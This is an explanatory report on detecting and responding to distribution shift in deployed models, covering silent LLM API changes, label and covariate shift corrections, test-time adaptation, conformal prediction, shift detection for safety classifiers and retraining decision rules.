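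The customer can isolate this cause by sending the same prompts again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed, and the customer needs a two-sample test to tell whether they differ by more than chance would explain. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to features such as the number of words in an answer. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of answers to a fixed set of prompts.

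*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper test that needs only the first word of each answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives every possible token a score z and chooses among them with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose two tokens tie for the highest score, each with a 50% chance, and a small change to the model raises one score by 0.05. That token's chance rises to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01.

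A prompt with a near tie is therefore an extremely sensitive detector at low temperature. The method, called **B3IT**, works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature available.
2. Keep five prompts that did not always produce the same first word.
3. Send each of these 50 times and record how often each word appears.
4. Every day, send each of them three more times and compare the results with the record.

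Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding and small variations in the computation make near ties behave like exact ones. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

If a prompt still splits evenly between two words, its three answers will all agree a quarter of the time by chance. All five prompts will do so only about once in 1,000 checks. After a change to the model, most of the prompts are likely to consistently get a single word. The researchers counted a change only if the average difference from the record stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more.

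Over 23 days, B3IT found eight changes among 53 endpoints. One matched a public changelog from the hosting company Together AI, which had announced that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The other seven had no direct confirmation. In laboratory tests, B3IT detected a single step of extra training with an AUROC of 0.87.

A related method tracks the probabilities that some endpoints report for each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used it to check 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might expect to be stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

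Neither method can distinguish a new model from a new graphics processor, or a harmful change from a harmless one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) therefore recommends that customers treat each update like a new version of any other software dependency and test it on their own application. A company could keep a few hundred real inputs with known correct answers and run them regularly. If the score on these stored cases falls, the model or the way the provider runs it has changed, because changes in the company's customers or data pipeline don't affect the stored cases. If the score stays the same while live results get worse, the cause is more likely the data.

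## How does the type of shift change the remedy?

A remedy can still rely on the old data for the distribution that the shift left unchanged, which is P(X|Y) after a label shift and P(Y|X) after a covariate shift. If the operator misidentifies the type of shift, the remedy relies on old data for a distribution that has changed.

| Type of shift | Usual remedy | New data it needs | What it assumes |
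|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Adjust the predicted probabilities | Unlabelled cases | P(X\|Y) has not changed |
| Covariate shift | Reweight the old labelled cases and retrain | Unlabelled cases | P(Y\|X) has not changed, and the new inputs also occurred before |
| Covariate shift from new equipment | Harmonise the inputs or fine-tune the model | Unlabelled inputs to harmonise, usually labels to fine-tune | Only the appearance of the inputs has changed |
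| Concept shift | Retrain on new labels | Labelled cases | The new labels are representative |

### Adjusting the probabilities for a label shift

An operator can correct for a label shift without retraining the model. Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability of class y for an input x:

p_new(y|x) = w(y) p_old(y|x) / Σ w(k) p_old(k|x)

The sum runs over all classes k, and w(y) is the new frequency of class y divided by the old one. If the share of sick patients in the clinic has risen from 50% to 80%, the weights are 1.6 for sick and 0.4 for healthy. For a patient with the finding, the 75% risk becomes

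1.6 × 0.75 / (1.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 92.3%

For a patient without it, the risk rises from 12.5% to 36.4%. In a simulated label shift, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found that estimated weights restored calibration almost as well as the true weights.

The clinic can estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled patients using expectation-maximisation. This procedure averages the model's predicted risks over the new patients, takes that average as the new prevalence, adjusts the risks to it, and repeats. The first average is 61.25%, the next two are about 68% and 73%, and the estimate eventually settles at 80%. Repeating the adjustment is correct only if the shift is a label shift, because under a covariate shift the first average is already the right answer.

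*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) gives theoretical support for the robustness that researchers have observed in maximum-likelihood estimates of this kind. But when González and colleagues tested prevalence estimators on several types of shift, many that worked well under label shift did not work well under the other types, and none worked well under every type.

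An estimator can also fail because the new labels follow different rules. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a group of patients labelled under a standard that could not represent one of the tumour classes. The estimation and detection procedures it tested did not reveal the missing class, so the correction had to be based on the documentation.

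### The wrong correction in the clinic

Suppose the clinic treats every patient whose predicted risk is above 30%. Before the correction, it treats only patients with the finding. After the correction, it treats everyone, because even patients without the finding have a predicted risk of 36.4%.

If the shift was actually a covariate shift, the original risks of 75% and 12.5% were still right. For every 1,000 patients, the correction leads the clinic to treat 220 more, over 190 of whom are healthy. The clinic could not detect the mistake from the unlabelled records, because the corrected risks average 80%, which matches the estimated prevalence, although only 61.25% of the patients are sick.

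Leaving the model alone can also do harm. If the shift was a label shift, the uncorrected model would leave those 220 patients untreated, 80 of whom would be sick.

The clinic doesn't have to be certain of the type to choose between these options. If p is the probability of a label shift and the only alternative is a covariate shift, the risk for a patient without the finding is

36.4% × p + 12.5% × (1 − p)

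This exceeds the 30% treatment threshold only if p is above about 73%, so a clinic that considers the two types equally likely should not treat these patients. With a threshold of 20%, p would only need to be above about 31%.

A weather forecaster could make a similar mistake by raising every predicted chance of rain because the month had been wet. The wet conditions are already among the model's inputs, so this would count the same evidence twice. Today's atmospheric conditions produce tomorrow's rain, so *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls label shift incoherent in this setting.

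### Reweighting and harmonising inputs

Practitioners can use importance weighting to retrain a model as well as to estimate its error. In the clinic, reweighting the old patients for a covariate shift would not change the predicted risks, because every patient with the finding gets the same weight and 75% of them are still sick. The right response is to leave the predicted risks as they are.

Reweighting helps when a model is too simple to fit all inputs well, because it improves the fit where the new inputs are. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses such weights to recalibrate a classifier for the new inputs, on the assumption that P(Y|X) has not changed.

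Very uneven weights greatly reduce the effective sample size. If a group grows from 1% of patients to 50%, each patient from that group in the old data gets a weight of 50. By the standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 patients in the old data then have an effective sample size of only about 40. If the old data contains no patients from the group, reweighting cannot help.

When a new scanner changes how images look, a hospital can harmonise them, which means processing them to look like images from the old scanner. It can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on images from the new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues argue that harmonisation works well for changes of scanner but fails for a change in prevalence.

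Other methods train a model so that its internal features have the same distribution in the old and new data. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) discusses a proof that this leads to errors when class frequencies differ. A model that diagnoses a disease, for example, would have to predict it equally often in both datasets. Its error rate in each is at least the difference between the share of patients it predicts are sick and the share who actually are. If 50% are sick in one dataset and 80% in the other, the two error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, however easy the disease is to recognise.

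None of these methods can correct a concept shift. If doctors narrow the definition of the disease so that only 40% of patients with the finding count as sick, the rate in the old records will still be 75%, no matter how the clinic weights them by input. The clinic needs labels that follow the new definition.

### Adapting to new inputs when the classes have changed

**Test-time adaptation** updates a model on unlabelled inputs while it is in use. Many versions are designed for changes such as blur or noise. One computes the average and spread of the model's internal features on each new batch, then rescales the features so that these match those from training. This can compensate for a camera that produces darker images. But if 90% of a batch shows pedestrians, the average is close to the features of a pedestrian, and subtracting it removes part of what distinguishes pedestrians from other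 objects.

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 methods for adapting to new data, including test-time adaptation, on 560 pairs of old and new distributions of images, text and tables. The methods often improved on the unadapted model when class frequencies stayed the same, but tended to do worse than that model when the frequencies changed severely.

The researchers then added two steps. They balanced the classes during training, using the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels, and adjusted the final probabilities for the estimated new class frequencies. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points after large changes in class frequencies, and changed it by less than half a point when the frequencies had stayed the same. An operator who suspects both types of shift may therefore be able to correct for both with little risk to accuracy, without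 first diagnosing which occurred. However, the benchmark assumes that the inputs of each class have changed only moderately.

The order in which cases arrive also seems to matter. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) tested adaptation on corrupted photographs from 100 classes, ordered so that images of the same class tended to arrive together. One method, DeYO, fell below 20% accuracy, while the unadapted model scored about 29%.

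*FRET* (2025) found much less damage on the same kind of photographs when the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Rescaling the features by batch gave 46% accuracy, compared with 48% when the classes were balanced and about 30% for the unadapted model. The damage may be smaller because a batch can still contain many classes when the overall mix is uneven, whereas a batch from a run of similar images may contain only a few.

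Adaptation methods that take the class mix into account can benefit from it. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. As images of the same class became more clustered, most adaptation methods did worse and stayed close to the unadapted model, but StatA and MOON, two methods that use the class mix, improved. When the classes arrived separately, StatA reached 54% accuracy and MOON reached 71%.

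Sometimes the wrong correction has almost no effect. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) applied a correction for changed inputs to streams in which only the class frequencies had changed. Even when the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

An operator can also correct for a change in class frequencies that never happened. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) took a model trained on data where some classes were more common than others and removed the influence of those frequencies from its predictions. This improved accuracy when the classes were about equally common in the new data but lowered it when they were as uneven as in training.

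Mistakes can build up during long deployments because the model learns from its own predictions. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests for this with a stream of about 446,000 images in which the same 50 of 1,000 classes dominate throughout. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) addresses the instability by choosing when to use a limited number of labels during deployment.

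### How often P(Y|X) changes in tables

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares 22 methods on census and traffic data, mostly by training models in one place and testing them in another. It uses DISDE, which divides a rise in loss between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X), to find out why accuracy fell.

In 169 pairs of places or periods, accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. The fall was mainly due to a change in P(Y|X) in 80% of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, or 87.2% according to a later section. The table shows seven examples. R² measures how well a model's accuracy on the old data predicted its accuracy on the new data, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

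| Prediction and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
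| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

When a change in P(Y|X) accounted for most of the drop in performance, models that did well on the old data were less reliably good on the new data. In the only example that follows one place over time, the shift was mostly in P(X). The high overall share of P(Y|X) shifts may therefore apply more to moving a model to a new state than to leaving it in service for several years.

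The ranking of methods also changed between shifts. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. It was competitive for moving house, taxi journeys and the change in age, but did worse in the other four settings. The moving-house and taxi shifts were mainly in P(Y|X) and the age shift was entirely in P(X), so knowing the type of shift would not have been enough to choose the method.

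*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) extends the comparison to eight datasets and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) were again the most common, and the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The underlying model and its settings mattered more than the set of distributions the robust methods were designed to handle.

Some of these changes in P(Y|X) may be by-products of label shift. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 kinds of model on 15 prediction tasks. Accuracy on the old data and the change in class frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. Training methods meant to withstand label shift did not close the gap between accuracy on the old and new data, but they had no data from the new distribution and so could not estimate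 its class frequencies.

Both results are compatible with the explanation in *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025). If a factor missing from the table affects both inputs and labels, a change in that factor can alter P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) at once. The assumptions behind corrections for pure label shift and pure covariate shift would then both be false.

Finding the variable missing from the data may help more than naming the type of shift. For the income model, Wang and colleagues found that P(Y|X) differed most between California and Puerto Rico among college-educated people in fields such as business and education. Adding 250 labelled cases from this group improved accuracy more than adding 250 random cases from Puerto Rico. The researchers suspected language affected these people's incomes, so they added a column for English proficiency. This improved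 all 22 methods in Puerto Rico but made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a remedy for one concept shift may not help with another.

### Adapting with a few labels

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied how much a few labels from the new distribution help a model adapt. They wrote each row of a table as text, such as "The age is 40", and used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers. They trained a small neural network on these numbers and fine-tuned it with 32 labelled cases from the new state.

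They tested this on 7,650 pairs of American states, using three census datasets. Among comparisons that one method won by more than one percentage point, their approach won 85% for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for public health insurance before fine-tuning, and 86%, 86% and 56% after it.

On the insurance data, the 32 labels improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points across all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points across the worst 500. The gain was larger where P(Y|X) had changed more. The operator could get this benefit without identifying the type of shift, although the researchers also used labelled cases from the new state to choose the model's settings.

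### A model built to expect drift

An alternative is to prepare a model for many kinds of shift in advance. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a version of TabPFN, a foundation model for tabular data, on synthetic datasets whose causal relationships change over time. These changes can produce covariate, label and concept shifts, alone or together. The model also receives the period each row comes from, which allows it to extrapolate a trend. On 18 datasets with shifts over time, eight of them synthetic, its accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest baseline.

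In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested this model on the 14 datasets they had used for CALD, their label-free detector. It lowered mean performance on the shifted data by 1.4 percentage points overall and by 2.2 points on the datasets with harmful shifts, and every harmful shift remained harmful.

The two results are compatible because the datasets differ. The model did measurably worse on three image benchmarks, PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds. PACS tests whether a model can recognise the same objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Waterbirds changes the backgrounds behind birds. Neither resembles a gradual trend over time. Nguyen and colleagues warn that adaptation is risky when a shift falls outside the family it was designed for, and recommend running a detector first. Their results on these benchmarks give little reason to doubt the model on tables that drift over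 time.

### When new labels are plentiful

Retraining on enough new labels can handle several types of shift at once. Suppose the clinic has confirmed diagnoses for 1,000 randomly chosen patients seen since the change, about 780 with the finding and 220 without. It can estimate the risk in each group by counting how many are sick. The estimates will usually be within about four percentage points of the true risk for patients with the finding and seven for those without it, whether the cause was a label shift, a covariate shift or a second illness.

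The clinic still has to decide whether to keep its old records, which remain useful for estimating the risks after a covariate shift but can mislead after a concept shift. If doctors narrowed the definition and the clinic pooled equal numbers of patients with the finding from before and after the change, it would estimate their risk at 57.5% instead of the new figure of 40%.

Identifying the type of shift is most valuable when labels are scarce. If the clinic has only 30 new diagnoses, about seven would be for patients without the finding. The clinic should expect about one of those seven to be sick under covariate shift and two or three under label shift. That difference is too small to base a treatment policy on. The share of sick patients among all 30 is somewhat better evidence about the type of shift. If the clinic can establish that it is a label shift, it can use its old records and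 the formula to correct every patient's risk estimate.

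## When is detection alone enough to act on?

An alarm is enough to act on if the response helps, or at least does little harm, whatever the type of shift. The argument for acting at once is that the damage grows with each day spent identifying the type. If a second illness raises the clinic's error rate from 20% to 38% and the clinic sees 20 patients a day, that adds 3.6 wrong predictions a day, or about 76 over a three-week investigation.

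An operator who doesn't know the type of shift can still stop the model, switch to a simpler fallback, send cases to human reviewers, collect labels, widen the model's stated uncertainty, or retrain. Each of these has drawbacks, so the operator still has to judge whether the shift is serious enough to justify them.

### Stopping, falling back and asking people

Stopping a model prevents further wrong predictions, but someone or something still has to make the decisions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls robots and other machines, notes that detection alone cannot prevent harm and that a safe stop does not ensure that the machine can resume its task. For example, a robot that stops while carrying a mug can put it down only if a suitable surface is within reach.

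Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, designed a fallback for controlling a local electricity grid. A neural network trained by trial and error normally controls the generators and batteries. The system also makes several estimates of how well the neural network's next action will turn out, and if they differ too much, a slower and more conservative optimiser takes control. The switch works the same way whether a heatwave, storm damage or a cyberattack made the conditions unfamiliar.

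According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), the safety value of switching from a model to a fallback depends on how many failures the monitor catches, how fast the switch is, how capable the fallback is, and whether the two can fail together. If a faulty sensor feeds both the model and the fallback, for example, switching achieves little.

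A fallback can also be worse than the model it replaces. Suppose the clinic can use a laboratory test that is right for 75% of sick patients and 75% of healthy ones, so its error rate is 25% whatever the prevalence. Switching to the test would reduce errors if a second illness had raised the model's error rate to 38%. It would increase them under the label shift, where the model's error rate is 14%, and increase them slightly under the covariate shift, where it is 22.25%.

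Human review has the same weakness if the reviewers are unreliable or too few. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assigned a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. They sent days with readings unlike the training data to a reviewer.

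At ten other river stations, this rule flagged every day. Reviewing everything gave the lowest loss at eight of them, but only if the reviewers never made mistakes and had unlimited time. If reviewers are right 95% of the time and warm and cool days are equally likely, the average loss per review rises from 1 unit to about 3.6, because reviewers sometimes miss a warm day too. Yu and colleagues also prove that review raises accuracy only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. In one of their tests, reviewers had to be right about 93% of the time.

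Reviewers also produce labels, which the operator can use to measure the harm, identify the type or retrain. Reviewers usually check the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, but this misses mistakes made with high confidence. *PairAudit* (2026), which proposes another way to choose cases, adds that errors may go unnoticed in the many cases reviewers have no time to check. Cases chosen for low confidence are also unrepresentative, so an operator who wants to estimate the error rate from their labels should add some cases chosen at random.

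### Prediction sets that widen after errors

A model can keep working after a shift if its predictions allow for more uncertainty. **Conformal prediction** replaces a single answer with a set of answers intended to contain the right one a fixed share of the time. Suppose a hospital forecasts the number of emergency patients each day, and on 90% of past days the forecast was wrong by at most 12. If the days are exchangeable, a range of 12 either side of the next forecast has about a 90% chance of containing the true number. After a shift, the range may contain the true number much less often.

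Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed correcting the range after every outcome. The method keeps a working error level a, which starts at the target α, here 10%. Each range uses the (1 − a) percentile of past errors. The update is

a_new = a_old + γ(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With γ = 0.005, a miss moves the hospital from the 90th percentile of past errors to the 90.45th, which widens the range. A hit moves it back by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

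The long-run share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of data, whatever the type of shift. After T predictions, the share differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT)

where a₁ is the starting level. For the hospital this is 181/T, so it would take 18,100 days, or about 50 years, to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of 10%. Steps ten times as large would cut this to about five years.

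Actual results can be much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès forecast ranges for the volatility of 12 stocks and measured how often the ranges contained the true value over periods of about two years. With a fixed error level, this rate strayed far from the 90% target on four of the stocks, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, the rate on those four stocks differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain, and the method also performed well on the other eight.

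*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) notes that large steps make the width of the sets unstable and that the sets can become infinite or empty. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row would push the hospital's error level below zero. Its next range would then include every possible number of patients, so it would be certain to be right but useless for planning shifts.

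The method can also make the ranges worse when nothing has changed. Over 10,000 days, even an ideal method with exactly a 10% chance of a miss each day would typically end up about 30 misses above or below the expected 1,000. A method that keeps the total within a fixed distance of the expected number forever must eventually correct for luck by making some ranges deliberately too wide or too narrow. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that a method can meet a limit on this deviation without accumulating errors at a faster rate on stable data if the limit grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of predictions, but not if the limit is tighter. Adaptive conformal inference with fixed steps enforces the tightest kind of limit, one that does not grow at all.

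These corrections are possible because the hospital learns the right answer every evening. A lender that waits years for its labels would need another method.

### A monitor for safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, which decide whether a message to a language model is harmful, also rarely get labels quickly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a detector and a label-free version of conformal prediction on four of these classifiers. The detector applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison to each classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores.

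Each of 800 simulated streams contained 500 harmless messages followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased or mixed-language ones. In 694 streams (86.8%), the detector raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream that had no change. With windows of 100, the average delay was 39.7 messages. The detector eventually raised an alarm on all 800 streams, so the 106 failures were all false alarms.

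Most of the new messages were harmful, so even a classifier that recognised all of them would produce a different distribution of scores. These results therefore measure how well the detector detects a change, not a loss of accuracy.

The four classifiers had false alarm rates between 2% and 9.5% when the harmless messages resembled those used to set the threshold. Leong also tested one classifier on a more realistic mixture of harmless messages, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, and its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of this traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

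After an alarm, the system tried to make its prediction sets reliable again by importance weighting the old messages, with weights from a domain classifier. For three of the four safety classifiers, the domain classifier separated old messages from new ones perfectly, using 768 to 4,096 internal features per message. Every old message therefore got the same minimum weight, so the correction had almost no effect, and the system gave no warning of this.

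Reducing the features to 32 numbers partly solved the problem. On one kind of shift, the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. But Leong did not measure how often the sets contained both "harmful" and "harmless". A set with both labels always contains the right answer, but it leaves the decision to a person.

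This response depends partly on the type of shift. Importance weighting assumes a covariate shift, but the old messages used to set the prediction sets were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful. Adaptive conformal inference avoids this assumption only because it receives the correct answer after each prediction.

### A rule for retraining

Retraining is the usual response when labels are available. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, gives a rule for when an alarm justifies it:

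retrain if P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

The churn cost is the cost of retraining when nothing has changed, including staff time, computing and the risk of releasing a worse model. The bias cost is the loss from leaving an outdated model in place after a shift. In one of Katz's examples, the churn cost is about $1,000 and an outdated forecasting model loses $500 a day. If the company would otherwise keep that model for ten days, the bias cost is $5,000, so retraining is worthwhile when the probability of a shift exceeds 20%.

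Even after an alarm, the probability of a shift can be lower than that. If a shift occurs on one day in 100, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects 80% of shifts, the probability of a shift after an alarm is 14%, so the company should not retrain on that alarm alone. Katz recommends assuming a higher prior probability around events such as product launches and price changes. If a shift is expected on one such day in ten, the probability after an alarm rises to 64%.

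The simple ratio also assumes that retraining cures the shift. If retraining removes only a share s of the bias cost, the condition becomes

P(shift) > churn cost / (s × bias cost)

With s = 50%, the company's threshold rises from 20% to 40%. If s is below 20%, the threshold exceeds 100%, so retraining would not be justified even if the company were certain that a shift had occurred. A pipeline fault can make s negative, because the new model learns from corrupted records.

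Katz suggests training a small "shadow" model on recent data to separate these cases. If the shadow model does much better than the deployed model, the data distribution has shifted. If both do badly, the problem may lie in the features, labels or pipeline.

The check would fail on the music service whose software recorded half of all subscribers as inactive, because a shadow model would do much better than the deployed model even though the subscribers have not changed. The deployed model predicts that everyone with a recorded zero will cancel, so it is now wrong about 48% of subscribers. A shadow model would learn that most people with a zero stay, predict that nobody will cancel, and be wrong about only 16%.

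### Alarms against a fixed schedule

An operator can also retrain at regular intervals and ignore alarms. Dasari's *When to Retrain* compared this schedule with two alarm-based policies in 3,933 runs of a simple linear model. One policy retrained when the recent error rate crossed a fixed threshold, and the other when ADWIN detected a change in the errors. Each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrains, and each new model took time to train and deploy.

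The table gives the average accuracy after the drift on synthetic data, for a model that did not learn between retrains.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | **70.3%** | **71.2%** | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | **60.1%** |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule clearly won under abrupt and gradual drift. It lost under recurring drift, where the relation between inputs and labels alternated every 1,000 steps, though it did not trail the error threshold by a statistically significant margin. It had the highest average accuracy on real data about network intrusions and loans.

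Both alarm-based policies used their limited retrains poorly. The error-threshold policy reacted to noise and used 66% to 77% of its retrains before the drift began. ADWIN triggered too few, using only 30% of its allowance under gradual drift. Slower deployment improved the error-threshold policy's accuracy after abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the policy could not start another retrain while one was in progress and so had retrains left when the drift came. An operator with no limit on retraining would not have run out.

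Slow deployment can also disrupt a fixed retraining schedule. When a retrain was due every 500 steps but each model took 520 steps to train and deploy, every other retrain was skipped.

When the model also learned a little from every new labelled case, the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons, including those on the real data. On the synthetic data, accuracy was about 77% with any policy, including no retraining at all, compared with an average of 66% for the fixed schedule without such updates.

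These results support acting without a diagnosis, but the conditions were favourable. Every label arrived immediately, and every synthetic drift changed P(Y|X), for which retraining on new labels is the right remedy. The experiment therefore could not show how useful a diagnosis would be.

Dasari also examined 590,000 online payments, some fraudulent, and found that 190 of the 428 features had shifted between the earlier and later halves, but the model's performance did not consistently fall. With samples this large, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.005 is enough for significance at the 0.1% level used, so many of the shifts may have been tiny. An operator who retrained whenever a feature shifted would have gained little. Monitoring the error rate didn't help either. Because fraud was rare, the error rate was so volatile that ADWIN used its entire allowance on false alarms in 51 of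 54 trial configurations.

### Forecasting what retraining would gain

An operator can estimate how much better a new model would be, rather than the probability of a shift. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this with a simple regression. The regression uses records of how earlier models performed on later data to forecast the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained. The method then compares the future cost of retraining now with the cost of keeping the current model. Because the forecasts are uncertain, it uses the 95th percentile of each as a pessimistic estimate.

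The total cost is

C = α × (number of retrains) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

where α is now the cost of one retrain, measured against the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. The table shows the results on Australian electricity data for cheap and expensive retraining. CARA is an earlier method that also takes costs into account.

| Method | Retrains (α = 0.1) | Total cost (α = 0.1) | Retrains (α = 0.9) | Total cost (α = 0.9) |
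|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Performance forecasts | 2.5 | **2.24** | 0.1 | **2.69** |
| Best possible schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained equally often whether the cost of retraining was low or high, because it cannot take that cost into account. The forecasting method retrained more when the cost was low and almost never when it was high. Regol and colleagues report that the forecasting method consistently beat the alternatives on seven datasets, but their results show CARA slightly ahead on one of these, the flight-delay dataset.

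Forecasting estimates the new model's error directly, so it does not rely on Katz's assumption that retraining fixes the shift. It does assume that performance will keep changing as it has in the past. A pandemic or a broken join would probably not follow that pattern, so the operator would still need a detector for sudden changes.

### How false alarms can flatter a detector

Researchers often test a drift detector by retraining a classifier after each alarm and measuring the classifier's accuracy. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) shows that a worthless detector can do well on such a test. The Electricity dataset records every half hour whether the electricity price in New South Wales rose or fell. Always predicting a fall is right 58% of the time, but rises and falls come in long runs, so repeating the previous label is right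 85% of the time.

Žliobaitė found that accuracy on one dataset rose with the frequency of random alarms, although these had nothing to do with drift. Suppose a classifier ignores its inputs, restarts after each alarm, and predicts whichever answer has been more common since the last restart. It scores 58% on this dataset if the detector never raises an alarm. If the detector raises one after every record, the classifier always repeats the previous answer and scores 85%. Many published methods for adapting to drift scored lower than that on the same dataset.

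In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Albert Bifet, one of ADWIN's two designers, criticizes the evaluation method in general on the same grounds. He shows that when successive data points depend on one another, a detector that fails to detect change can still improve a classifier's accuracy, and he proposes that researchers stop judging detectors by classifier accuracy alone. Regol and colleagues also used the electricity data, but they penalized each retrain, so frequent alarms counted against a method.

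Better accuracy after an alarm is weak evidence that the alarm was right. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) compared classifiers that adapt to detected drift with classifiers that do not, and found that the type of classifier often mattered more than whether it adapted to drift.

### When to diagnose first

Retraining, or any other default remedy, is sometimes the wrong one. Whether to diagnose before applying it depends on what a mistake would cost and how much damage occurs in the meantime. Let p be the probability that the default remedy is wrong and W the cost of applying it wrongly. Diagnosis takes d days, the shift causes a loss of L per day until then, and the investigation itself costs c. If the diagnosis is reliable, the operator should diagnose first when

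pW > dL + c

Suppose a wrong remedy costs $20,000, the shift causes $1,000 in losses a day, and diagnosis takes five days and costs $2,000. Diagnosing first costs $7,000, including the losses over those five days, so it is worthwhile only if the default remedy has more than a 35% chance of being wrong. These figures are illustrative, but an operator should try to estimate the same quantities.

A safe fallback changes the decision because it reduces losses during diagnosis. If it cuts the daily loss to $200, including the cost of running it, diagnosing first costs $3,000, and the threshold for doing so falls to a 15% chance of a wrong remedy. An operator who puts that chance at 25% should diagnose first if a fallback is available, and otherwise apply the default remedy immediately. At that probability, diagnosis is worthwhile only if it takes less than 15 days with the fallback, or less than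 three days without it.

The case for acting at once is stronger when the remedy can be undone. If the operator could restore the old model within a day, so that a mistake cost only $5,000, diagnosing first would never be worthwhile without the fallback. An unreliable diagnosis also favours acting at once. If it catches only half the cases in which the default is wrong, the thresholds for diagnosing first double to 70% without the fallback and 30% with it.

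## What has happened to deployed systems when their data shifted?

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) points out that most studies of how clinical models perform over time use research datasets rather than scores produced by deployed models. In a live system, someone has to notice the shift and decide how to respond. Researchers who replay stored records can check a monitor against events whose dates they know, but no one had to act on its alarms.

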